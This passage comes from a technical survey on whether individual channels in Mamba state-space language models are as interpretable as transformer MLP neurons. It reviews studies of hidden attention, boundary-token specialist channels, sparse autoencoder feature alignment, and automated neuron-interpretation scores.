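If we rank texts by $y_d$, the first token comes out higher, even though the channel contributes almost nothing there. If we rank by $o_d$, the second comes out higher, and if we rank by the stored state, the two are tied. A slightly negative gate also reverses the sign of the readout. When $z_d = -1.28$, the gate is about $-0.28$, so a readout of $y_d = 40$ becomes an output of about $-11$, and the channel subtracts its output vector.

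The gated output $o_d$ is the closest match to a neuron's activation, because each multiplies an output column. Other quantities suit other questions, such as $x_d$ for what a channel stores and $\Delta_d$ for when it stores it. Researchers have to specify exactly which quantity they label. For example, Wang and colleagues compared transformer neurons with Mamba's "post-SiLU activations", which could mean either $x$ or the gate, because the block applies SiLU in both places. Neither includes what the channel reads from its memory.

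### Hidden attention in channels and heads

A channel's memory can also be described by how much each earlier token contributes to its readout. Ali and colleagues obtained this description by writing out the recurrence from the first token on. Leaving aside the direct contribution from the input, the result for channel $d$ is

$$y_{t,d} = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha^{(d)}_{t,s}\, x_{s,d}, \qquad \alpha^{(d)}_{t,s} = \Delta_{s,d} \sum_{n=1}^{N} C_{t,n}\, B_{s,n}\, \exp\!\Big(A[d,n] \sum_{k=s+1}^{t} \Delta_{k,d}\Big).$$

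The numbers $\alpha^{(d)}_{t,s}$ form a table called hidden attention, with one row and one column per token, like the table of weights that an attention head computes. Unlike softmax attention weights, the entries can be negative, and a row need not add up to 1.

Each Mamba-1 channel has its own hidden attention table, which is the sum of 16 tables, one for each state coordinate. Mamba-130m therefore has 36,864 channel tables, while Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size, has 144 attention heads. But the Mamba tables are far from independent, because all channels in a block share $B$ and $C$.

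In Mamba-2, one decay and one step size serve a whole head, so all the channels in the head share one table. A block with 1536 channels and a head size of 64 has 24 tables. The head is therefore a candidate unit of analysis alongside the channel. The head determines which earlier tokens matter, while the channel determines what content passes from those tokens and how the gate scales it. In Mamba-1, a single channel does all of this, and Dao and Gu describe it as a head with only one channel.

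Even Mamba-2's heads are less separate than those of a standard transformer, because they typically share $B$ and $C$ across the block. Dao and Gu compared this with other ways of sharing parameters between heads, holding the total state size fixed, and found that it performed best.

The gate can suppress a token's contribution even when its entry in the hidden attention table is large. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) therefore traces each token's contribution through the gate and the output projection. The paper tests this method on small models trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens, where the correct source of each copied token is known. Average precision, which rewards ranking the correct sources above the others, rose from 0.36 with hidden attention to as much as 0.47 in Mamba-1, and from 0.49 to 0.86 in Mamba-2. The gate may explain part of this gain, but the method also accounts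 for the convolution and the output projection.

This method cannot be exact with the SiLU after the convolution, because the SiLU acts on a sum over four tokens and its output does not split into one part per token. Pitorro and Treviso approximate the split by applying SiLU to each token's part separately. They also trained a version of Mamba without this SiLU, which made the split exact without hurting performance on their task.

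### Equal counts of unequal units

Mamba-130m has 24 blocks with 1536 channels each, or 36,864 in total. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, and Hugging Face's *pythia-160m / config.json* lists 3072 neurons per layer, which also makes 36,864. The totals match because both models have a residual stream of width 768, and Gu and Dao used two Mamba blocks, each twice as wide as the stream, for every transformer layer, whose MLP is usually four times as wide as the stream.

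Mamba's channels and Pythia's neurons are equal in number, but the channels also have to move information between tokens, because each pair of Mamba blocks replaces an attention layer as well as an MLP. In Pythia, the attention heads do this.

The same configuration file lists GELU as the activation function, so Pythia's neurons have no gate. A SwiGLU block needs three weight matrices where an ordinary MLP needs two, so a SwiGLU version of the model with the same number of parameters would have 2048 neurons per layer, or 24,576 in total. The comparison would then no longer have equal numbers of units, so it would have to report the share of interpretable units as well as the count.

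### Reasons to expect more or less meaning in a channel

The convolution, the memory and the gate never move content from one channel to another, so a channel reads from its memory only what it stored there earlier. A block could keep a lasting fact, such as whether a quotation is open, in one channel and make it available at every token until the quotation ends. An MLP neuron would have to detect the open quotation again at each token, using information that attention had brought there. This continuity is a reason to expect some channels to have a stable meaning, though only within a block.

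Channels also differ in how long they retain information. In *LongMamba*, Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025) plotted the hidden attention of five channels from one layer of Mamba-130m on a text of 2000 tokens. Three drew only on nearby tokens, while two drew on almost the whole text. They changed how the long-range channels handle texts longer than those in training, so that tokens with small step sizes neither enter the memory nor cause it to decay. This raised accuracy on a benchmark of long texts to as much as 4.8 times that of the original model, so the distinction between the two kinds of channel seems to matter for what the model can do.

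However, Gu and Dao's initial step sizes give channels different timescales before any training, so a difference in timescale does not by itself show a difference in meaning. A channel's timescale can also change with the text, because its step size depends on the input.

The shared $B$ and $C$ are a reason to expect single channels to be less informative. When $C$ has a large entry for state coordinate 3, the block reads coordinate 3 in all 1536 channels, whether or not its content is useful in each one. A rise in $y_d$ may therefore reflect a change across the whole block. The gate can suppress unneeded channels, so this concern applies more to labels based on $y_d$ than to labels based on $o_d$.

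Limited memory may also force channels to hold several features at once. Mamba-130m stores 589,824 numbers in its state, regardless of the text's length. Pythia-160M stores a key and a value for every token in every layer, which comes to 18,432 numbers per token. It passes Mamba's total after 32 tokens, and at its full context length of 2048 tokens it stores 64 times as much as Mamba.

A recurrent model may also need to remember when something happened. To reproduce each of $d$ features after a delay of $\tau$ tokens, its state must keep $d(\tau+1)$ combinations of feature and age available, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). With 2000 features and a delay of 20 tokens, that is 42,000 combinations, more than the 24,576 state coordinates in one Mamba block. The model can use superposition to fit them in, or it can drop features. In the very small networks that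 the survey describes, training tended to keep a feature at all the required ages or drop it altogether. A crowded state need not make every channel polysemantic, since some channels could hold one feature while others hold many.

A channel could also carry two unrelated features by using the sign of its output, strongly positive for one and strongly negative for the other, like the two features that share an axis in the toy model of superposition. A GELU neuron can barely do this because its output has almost no negative range, but a SwiGLU neuron can. Researchers who compared Mamba's channels only with Pythia's GELU neurons could therefore mistake an effect of gating for an effect of the recurrence.

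## What studies of individual channels and learned features have found

Researchers found readable single units in gated recurrent networks years before Mamba. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), a widely used recurrent architecture of the 2010s, keeps a vector of memory cells $c$ and updates it with elementwise gates:

$$c_t = f_t * c_{t-1} + i_t * g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t * \tanh(c_t).$$

In an LSTM, the gates $f$, $i$ and $o$ set how much each cell keeps, takes in and puts out. A change of basis that mixes cells would not preserve the elementwise products, and the tanh function is preserved only by reordering cells or flipping their signs. The cells therefore have a privileged basis for much the same reasons as Mamba's inner channels.

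Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. They colored the text by the value of one cell at a time. One cell was active inside quotations, another tracked position in the line, and a third tracked how deeply the code was nested. They picked these examples by hand, and a large portion of the cells had no clear interpretation.

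Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a more striking case in an LSTM variant with 4096 units, trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. A threshold on one unit classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4096. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the model write positive or negative reviews. If the network had stored sentiment along a random direction, each unit's component would typically have been about 1/64 of the direction's length, and no single unit would have classified reviews almost as well as all 4096 together. This "sentiment neuron" is good evidence of observed alignment, but only for one feature in one model.

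Studies of Mamba have tested raw channels, heads, coordinates of vectors as wide as the residual stream, and features learned by sparse autoencoders. Results for one kind of unit do not carry over to the others, because a model can have very readable learned features even when its raw channels are unreadable.

### Channels and heads that respond to boundary tokens

Pierro and Abreu zeroed outlier channels and showed that some channels matter, but not what those channels respond to. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, connected a unit's response to its effect, where a unit is a channel in Mamba-1 or a head in Mamba-2. They studied what they call the state sink, the tendency of Mamba's step size $\Delta$ to rise at boundary tokens such as newlines and the start-of-sequence marker. For each unit, they took the input to the softplus that produces $\Delta$, averaged it over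 each of four classes of token, and subtracted its average over other tokens. A unit counts as a start specialist if the difference exceeds 0.5 only for the start marker.

By this definition, 19.4% of the channels in Mamba-130m are start specialists, compared with 29.4% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 5% to 8% of the heads in Mamba-2. The specialists are concentrated in certain layers. In Mamba-130m, they make up 76% of the channels in the first layer but 0.5% in the median layer.

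Jiang and Zhang then removed the specialists' output and measured the loss on the first eight tokens after the start marker. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen units. In Mamba-130m, removing the specialists raised the loss by 3.76 nats more than the control did, on both WikiText-2 and a sample of the Pile. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1, the difference was 2.13 nats on WikiText-2 and 1.64 on the Pile sample. In the two larger Mamba-2 models, it ranged from about 0.8 to 2.3 nats, depending on the model, the text and the random control.

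These channels and heads therefore matter for the behavior that the measurement suggests. To test whether others matter too, Jiang and Zhang selected a second set of Mamba-2 heads, those with the highest activation. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, only 13 of these 254 heads were also start specialists. The table gives the rise in loss after the start marker, in nats, beyond the rise for random heads.

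| Heads removed | Mamba-2, 1.3B | Mamba-2, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Start specialists | 0.81 | 1.70 |
| Most active heads | 3.22 | 2.40 |
| Start specialists, without the shared heads | −1.11 | 0.82 |
| Most active heads, without the shared heads | 2.01 | −0.16 |

In both models, the most active heads had at least as large an effect as the specialists. In the larger model, almost all of that effect came from the 13 heads that were in both groups, and the other 241 most active heads had no more effect than random ones. In the smaller model, the most active heads had a large effect even without the shared heads, while the remaining specialists had less effect than random heads. Selecting heads by high activation can therefore find an important group, but activation is a poor guide to which heads in that group matter.

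The heads also turned out not to act through the step size $\Delta$. Changing its input-dependent part in the Mamba-2 specialists moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while removing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. In Mamba-130m, a Mamba-1 model, setting the specialists' step sizes to zero raised the loss after the start marker by 3.02 nats, close to the 3.97 from removing their output. However, the two interventions on $\Delta$ are not equivalent, because a step size of exactly zero stopped the Mamba-1 channels from writing altogether, whereas the learned bias kept the step size positive in Mamba-2.

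Jiang and Zhang conclude that the measurement identifies the causal units in Mamba-1 but not in Mamba-2. One of their controls weakens the conclusion about Mamba-1. Removing the start specialists from the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 reduced its success at retrieving a fact hidden in a 1024-token text from 30 of 30 trials to none. Removing the same number of other channels, chosen for their large step-size inputs, also reduced success to zero, so several different sets of Mamba-1 channels are indispensable, at least for retrieval. In Mamba-2, the corresponding control left retrieval intact.

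It is also doubtful that the response belongs to individual channels. Jiang and Zhang sorted the channels of each Mamba-1 layer into random groups of up to 64 and classified each group by its average. The share of start specialists stayed at 29% to 30% at every group size. One explanation is that many channels in the same layer respond alike, which would fit the finding that specialists make up as much as 92.9% of a layer in this model. If thousands of channels share a response, it is weak evidence that each channel has its own meaning.

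Many units also respond to more than one class. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1, 29.6% of channels passed the threshold for exactly two classes, about as many as the start specialists. The share was 27% to 35% for heads in the two larger Mamba-2 models and 2% to 12% for attention heads in Pythia. The Pythia figure was computed from attention weights with a different threshold, so the gap may come from the measurement. The comparison between Mamba-2 and Pythia also leaves out transformer neurons.

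### Scaling coordinates in one layer

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, tried to improve Mamba by multiplying parts of its activations, which they call subspaces, by constants. In Mamba-130m they select 668 of 768 subspaces, which suggests that each is a single coordinate of a vector as wide as the residual stream. The block has 1536 inner channels, so these are probably coordinates of the block's output, where the architecture provides no privileged basis.

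They chose layer 20 because several statistics of its parameters stood out, and kept the coordinates that varied most across texts. They set each one to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly. They multiplied the 435 coordinates whose removal lowered accuracy the most by 5, and another 155 by 2. They tuned these factors on the Pile alone and applied the same procedure to other state-space models. Performance improved by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks.

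Amplifying the selected coordinates did not change Mamba's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The score stayed at 72.5%, whereas it fell to 67.0% when random coordinates were amplified, to 61.5% when all coordinates were amplified equally, and to 33.5% when those with high variance at the layer's output projection were amplified. Because the intervention changed 590 of 768 coordinates together, it also can't show that any one of them has a meaning.

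The same study looked for coordinates involved in recalling particular facts, in Mamba and in GPT-2 Small, a transformer with a residual stream of the same width. In Mamba's first layer, nearly every coordinate was in every set. Sets for prompts about the same relation shared 744 of the 768 coordinates on average, and sets for different relations shared 749. In the last layer, the overlap (shared coordinates divided by all coordinates in either set) was 0.72 within a relation and 0.65 between relations. In GPT-2's last layer, it was 0.38 and 0.23, with only 60 to 76 shared coordinates. GPT-2's last-layer coordinates were more specific by this measure, but the two models had different training data, and the comparison again concerns vectors as wide as the residual stream.

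### Similar features in Mamba and Pythia

The most careful comparison of transformers and state-space models uses sparse autoencoders. Wang and colleagues trained one after every block of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130m, which share a tokenizer and were both trained on the Pile. Each autoencoder has 24,576 features for a residual stream of 768 coordinates. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's features for the one whose activations correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens of web text. They repeated the search within Pythia to see how much features vary when the architecture stays the same.

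| Where the best match for a Pythia feature comes from | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba-130m | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained from another random seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with autoencoders trained from another seed | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture lowered the correlations only slightly more than changing the seed did. Mamba has twice as many blocks as Pythia, so the search in Mamba had twice as many candidates, which tends to raise the best correlation somewhat. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match with a correlation above 0.95. These were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate whether each feature's strongest examples had a consistent theme, and most features with correlations below about 0.2 did not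 have one. They report that repeating the analysis with RWKV supported their conclusions.

The correlations between features don't depend on the coordinates of either model. If one rotated a residual stream, the autoencoder's learned directions could rotate with it, and every feature would be active on the same tokens as before. So we can't use the correlations to determine whether features line up with the axes.

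As a baseline, Wang and colleagues computed the same best correlations between raw units, comparing Pythia's MLP neurons with Mamba's activations after SiLU, and found almost no similarity. But a unit can be interpretable without matching anything in the other model. For example, a Pythia neuron could clearly respond to French, and a Mamba channel to open quotations, even if neither had a counterpart. A low score was also likely whatever the architecture, since earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, found that only 1% to 5% of neurons recur between GPT-2 models trained from different seeds.

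In the same study, Wang and colleagues traced how Mamba, after seeing A followed by B, predicts B when A appears again. The information about B entered the memory of layer 17 one token late, because the convolution first combined A and B with the token after them. A channel that is active at one token may therefore be storing information about the previous token, so labeling Mamba channels by the tokens that activate them may be misleading.

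### Near-complete alignment or five percent?

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, reported that 99.98% of Mamba-130m's features align with a feature in Pythia-70m. They took one sparse autoencoder from the middle of each model, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia, and ran both on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For every pair of features, they computed the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both were active divided by the number on which at least one was. They counted a Mamba feature as aligned if its similarity to its best match in Pythia exceeded 0.35.

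All the best ratios lay between 0.234 and 0.412. Two equally frequent features share only 52% of their active tokens at a ratio of 0.35 and 58% at 0.412, so "aligned" means that about half of the activity coincides. Nagaraj and colleagues set the threshold after looking at the distribution and left a comparison with random pairs to future work.

Such a comparison could change the conclusion. Two unrelated features that are each active on a share $p$ of tokens have an expected ratio of about

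$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p},$$

which is 0.38 for $p = 0.55$. A feature that is active on 38% of tokens would also reach 0.38 with any partner that is always active. Features of a sparse autoencoder should be active much less often than this. But the study counts any value above zero as active, and the results fall in a suspiciously narrow band. The single-token features that Wang and colleagues matched almost perfectly should have produced some ratios near 1.

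The three features below the threshold all had low overlap with Pythia. One was active on the headings above external links at the end of Wikipedia articles, and another on the slashes in web addresses. Nagaraj and colleagues examined the third, feature 4454, most closely. It responded to times in tables, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in foreign words, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after times in tables. The researchers suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated formatting details in one feature.

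A simpler explanation is that Mamba's autoencoder had fewer than half as many features, which made it more likely to combine several concepts in one feature. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, saw this effect of size within a single transformer, Gemma-2-2B. A dictionary of about 65,000 features separated concepts better than one of about 16,000 on all five of their datasets. Feature 4454, which Nagaraj and colleagues call a neuron, is also a learned direction in the residual stream, so it is not evidence that Mamba's channels are polysemantic.

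Mohan and colleagues seem to find the opposite of near-complete alignment. They state that only 5% of features are transferable between Mamba and a transformer. The passage that gives this figure does not define "transferable", so the two percentages can't be put on one scale. The studies also differ in nearly every other respect:

| | Nagaraj and colleagues | Mohan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
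| Transformer | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 Small |
| Training text of the two models | The Pile for both | The Pile for Mamba, WikiText-2 for GPT-2 |
| Autoencoder for Mamba | Expands 768 coordinates to 12,288 features | Compresses 768 coordinates to 230 |
| What counts as a match | Overlap of active tokens above 0.35 | "Transferable", without a stated criterion |
| Result | 99.98% | 5% |

The compression matters most, because an autoencoder with fewer features than coordinates has to combine several properties of the text in each feature, and there is little reason to expect two models' features to combine the same ones. Mohan and colleagues describe their autoencoder as a compact summary of the activations, not as a dictionary of single-meaning features. A different training text makes agreement even less likely.

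The two results do not contradict each other, because features can be active on the same text and still have different effects on what the model does next. Mohan and colleagues also report a similarity of 0.78 between the activations of Mamba and the transformer, but a functional similarity of only 0.23. Nagaraj and colleagues measured only whether features were active on the same text, and they used a lenient threshold. Wang and colleagues' study is the most reliable of the three because it compared models trained on the same data, used equally large dictionaries and measured how much two runs of one architecture differ.

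Features that seem interpretable still need to be checked against a control. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, trained a six-layer Mamba on stock-market data. At first, its autoencoder features identified rising, falling and sideways markets with a perfect F1 score of 1.00 (F1 combines precision and recall). They then removed the inputs that had helped define the market labels, along with a training objective that rewarded the model for predicting those labels. The score fell to 0.398, compared with 0.364 for features from an untrained Mamba and 0.435 for a simple classifier on the raw inputs. The features had also seemed to shift from polysemantic to single-meaning across the layers, but this trend disappeared under better measures. The studies of Mamba language models described above report no comparison with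 an untrained Mamba.

All of these autoencoders were trained on vectors, but the memory of a Mamba-2 or RWKV head is a matrix. *WriteSAE* (2026) extends the method to recurrent state, and this could eventually show whether the features learned from that state align with single rows or columns.

### A feature traced to one channel

Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns a sparse set of features, but it uses them to predict a layer's output from its input. In transformers, researchers usually fit transcoders to the MLP. The blog post *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* fits one to a whole Mamba block, because Mamba has no separate MLP.

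The post examines one feature in a four-layer Mamba trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After "I'm so", the model predicts words such as "excited". If an earlier sentence mentions eating toast for breakfast, the model predicts "hungry" instead, and feature 3498 in layer 1 becomes strongly active. Artificially activating this feature after "I'm so" also produced "hungry", and activating it during longer stories turned them towards food and cooking. These interventions are good evidence that the feature has a coherent effect.

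The post then attributes most of the feature's activation to a single raw channel, channel 920 in layer 0, which carries information from the word "eat" to the end of the text. If this is right, channel 920 is a rare example of a Mamba channel with an identifiable function, at least on one prompt.

The evidence for the channel is much weaker than the evidence for the feature. The attribution replaces the convolution and the gate with simple scale factors, which the post describes as a brute approximation. The printed formula also multiplies the channels' values directly by a direction in the residual stream, omitting the output projection between them. Unless the program includes this projection, the number 920 may refer to the wrong unit. The post does not report the effect of setting channel 920 to zero, which would be an easy check. It also gives no other texts on which the channel is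 active, so carrying the word "eat" could be one of many things the channel does.

The method is also limited on Mamba. The transcoder receives only the residual vector at the current token, while the Mamba block also uses its memory of earlier tokens. The transcoder therefore has no access to what the block retrieves from that memory unless an earlier block has already added it to the residual stream.

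### How readable transformer neurons are

Recent studies have found transformer neurons more interpretable than earlier studies did, so the baseline for comparison is shifting. The most direct evidence comes from automated interpretation, in which one language model explains the units of another. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) applied this method to 100 random neurons per model. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron based on the texts that activated it most strongly. Using only this description, it then predicted whether the neuron was active in each of 20 new examples, half of which activated it. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

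Korznikov and colleagues trained a five-layer Sparse Transformer on TinyStories. Each MLP has 8192 neurons, and all but the eight most active are set to zero at each token. They compared it with dense models, which lack this restriction.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the Sparse Transformer | 1024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
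| Dense, same width | 8192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The Sparse Transformer's score is 43% higher than that of the dense model with the same loss. The relative gap is larger when measured from chance, which the Sparse Transformer exceeds by 0.366 and the dense model by 0.105. All four models apply ReLU to each neuron separately, which gives them a privileged basis in the architectural sense, but their neurons range from almost unreadable to mostly clear. In this experiment, the difference came from how few neurons could be active at once.

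Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP to imitate a sparse one and estimated that each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons. This is superposition in a setting where the original features are known. Unlike the sparse MLP, Mamba doesn't limit the number of active channels, and SiLU is zero only when its input is zero. This is a reason to expect Mamba's channels to resemble the dense neurons more than the sparse ones, though nobody has tested this.

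In ordinary large transformers, some neurons correspond to learned features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained two sparse autoencoders on the output of one MLP in Gemma 3 4B, with different random seeds and 262,144 features each. About 4.4% of the features aligned with the output vector of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.5 for both the feature's reading and writing directions. These features accounted for 19.2% of all activations. They were also far more stable across seeds, with 83.4% reappearing in the second autoencoder, compared with 1.2% of the others.

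A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost never come so close to a given neuron's output vector. The result is therefore evidence that features align with individual neurons in a transformer's MLP. Studies of Mamba lack this kind of evidence, but the same test would work there. One could train an autoencoder on the output of a Mamba block and count the features that match a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, since each column belongs to one inner channel.

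A feature can align with a neuron that also has other meanings. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the gate weights of single neurons in Gemma-2-2B into parts. One neuron in layer 18 had separate parts for expressions of time, negation and programming terms for graphical interfaces. For each part, another language model wrote 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 neutral ones. The activating sentences produced higher peak activations than the neutral ones for all the parts shown. Because this neuron is gated, it is more similar to a Mamba channel than a GELU neuron is.

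A neuron with several meanings can still be a useful unit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that researchers turned to sparse autoencoders before finding out how much they could explain with neurons alone, and that new methods should include neurons as a baseline. It suggests that gated MLPs may have let models represent more features while keeping activations sparse. But it says that a reasonably complete explanation of a behavior still involves too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

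Fereidouni and colleagues measured how distinctly each unit's activations differ between concepts such as nouns and verbs, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Gemma-2-2B, average scores across five datasets ranged from 0.31 to 0.41 for coordinates of the hidden state passed between layers, and from 0.43 to 0.71 for autoencoder features. They call these coordinates "neurons", but they are not MLP neurons, and the hidden state has no privileged basis. Their score also gives the maximum of 1 to any unit that is active for only one concept, which favors features that are rarely active.

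### The missing comparison of channels and neurons

No published study appears to have used a single method to score the interpretability of both raw Mamba or RWKV channels and transformer neurons. Wang and colleagues' baseline covers both kinds of unit, but it measures whether they match rather than how interpretable they are. Jiang and Zhang compare Mamba channels with attention heads. Mohan and colleagues come closest, counting the coordinates in Mamba and GPT-2 that respond reliably to a particular token. In Mamba, the count was highest in the early layers and fell with depth, while in GPT-2 it was low and steady. But in both models, the number of coordinates examined appears to equal the width of the residual stream, so they are neither inner channels nor MLP neurons.

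Korznikov and colleagues' scoring procedure would need little change for such a comparison, because it requires only one number per token. The gated output $o_d$ is the natural choice for a Mamba channel. However, the describing model would need long texts, because a channel can respond to something it stored hundreds of tokens earlier. A short excerpt would then omit the cause and make an interpretable channel look meaningless.

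The sample would also have to be larger. With 100 units per model, each score is uncertain by about 0.05, so a difference of less than about 0.07 between channels and neurons could be chance. With a thousand units per model, that threshold would fall to roughly 0.02.

Scores for randomly rotated directions would matter as much as scores for the original units. If channels scored 0.60 and random mixtures of them also scored 0.60, the channels would be no better than arbitrary directions, however they compared with neurons. An untrained model would be another control. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites a paper titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A unit in an untrained network can respond consistently to one token because that token's random embedding happens to suit the unit's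 random weights. A high score for a Mamba channel would therefore be informative only as far as it exceeded the score of an untrained one.
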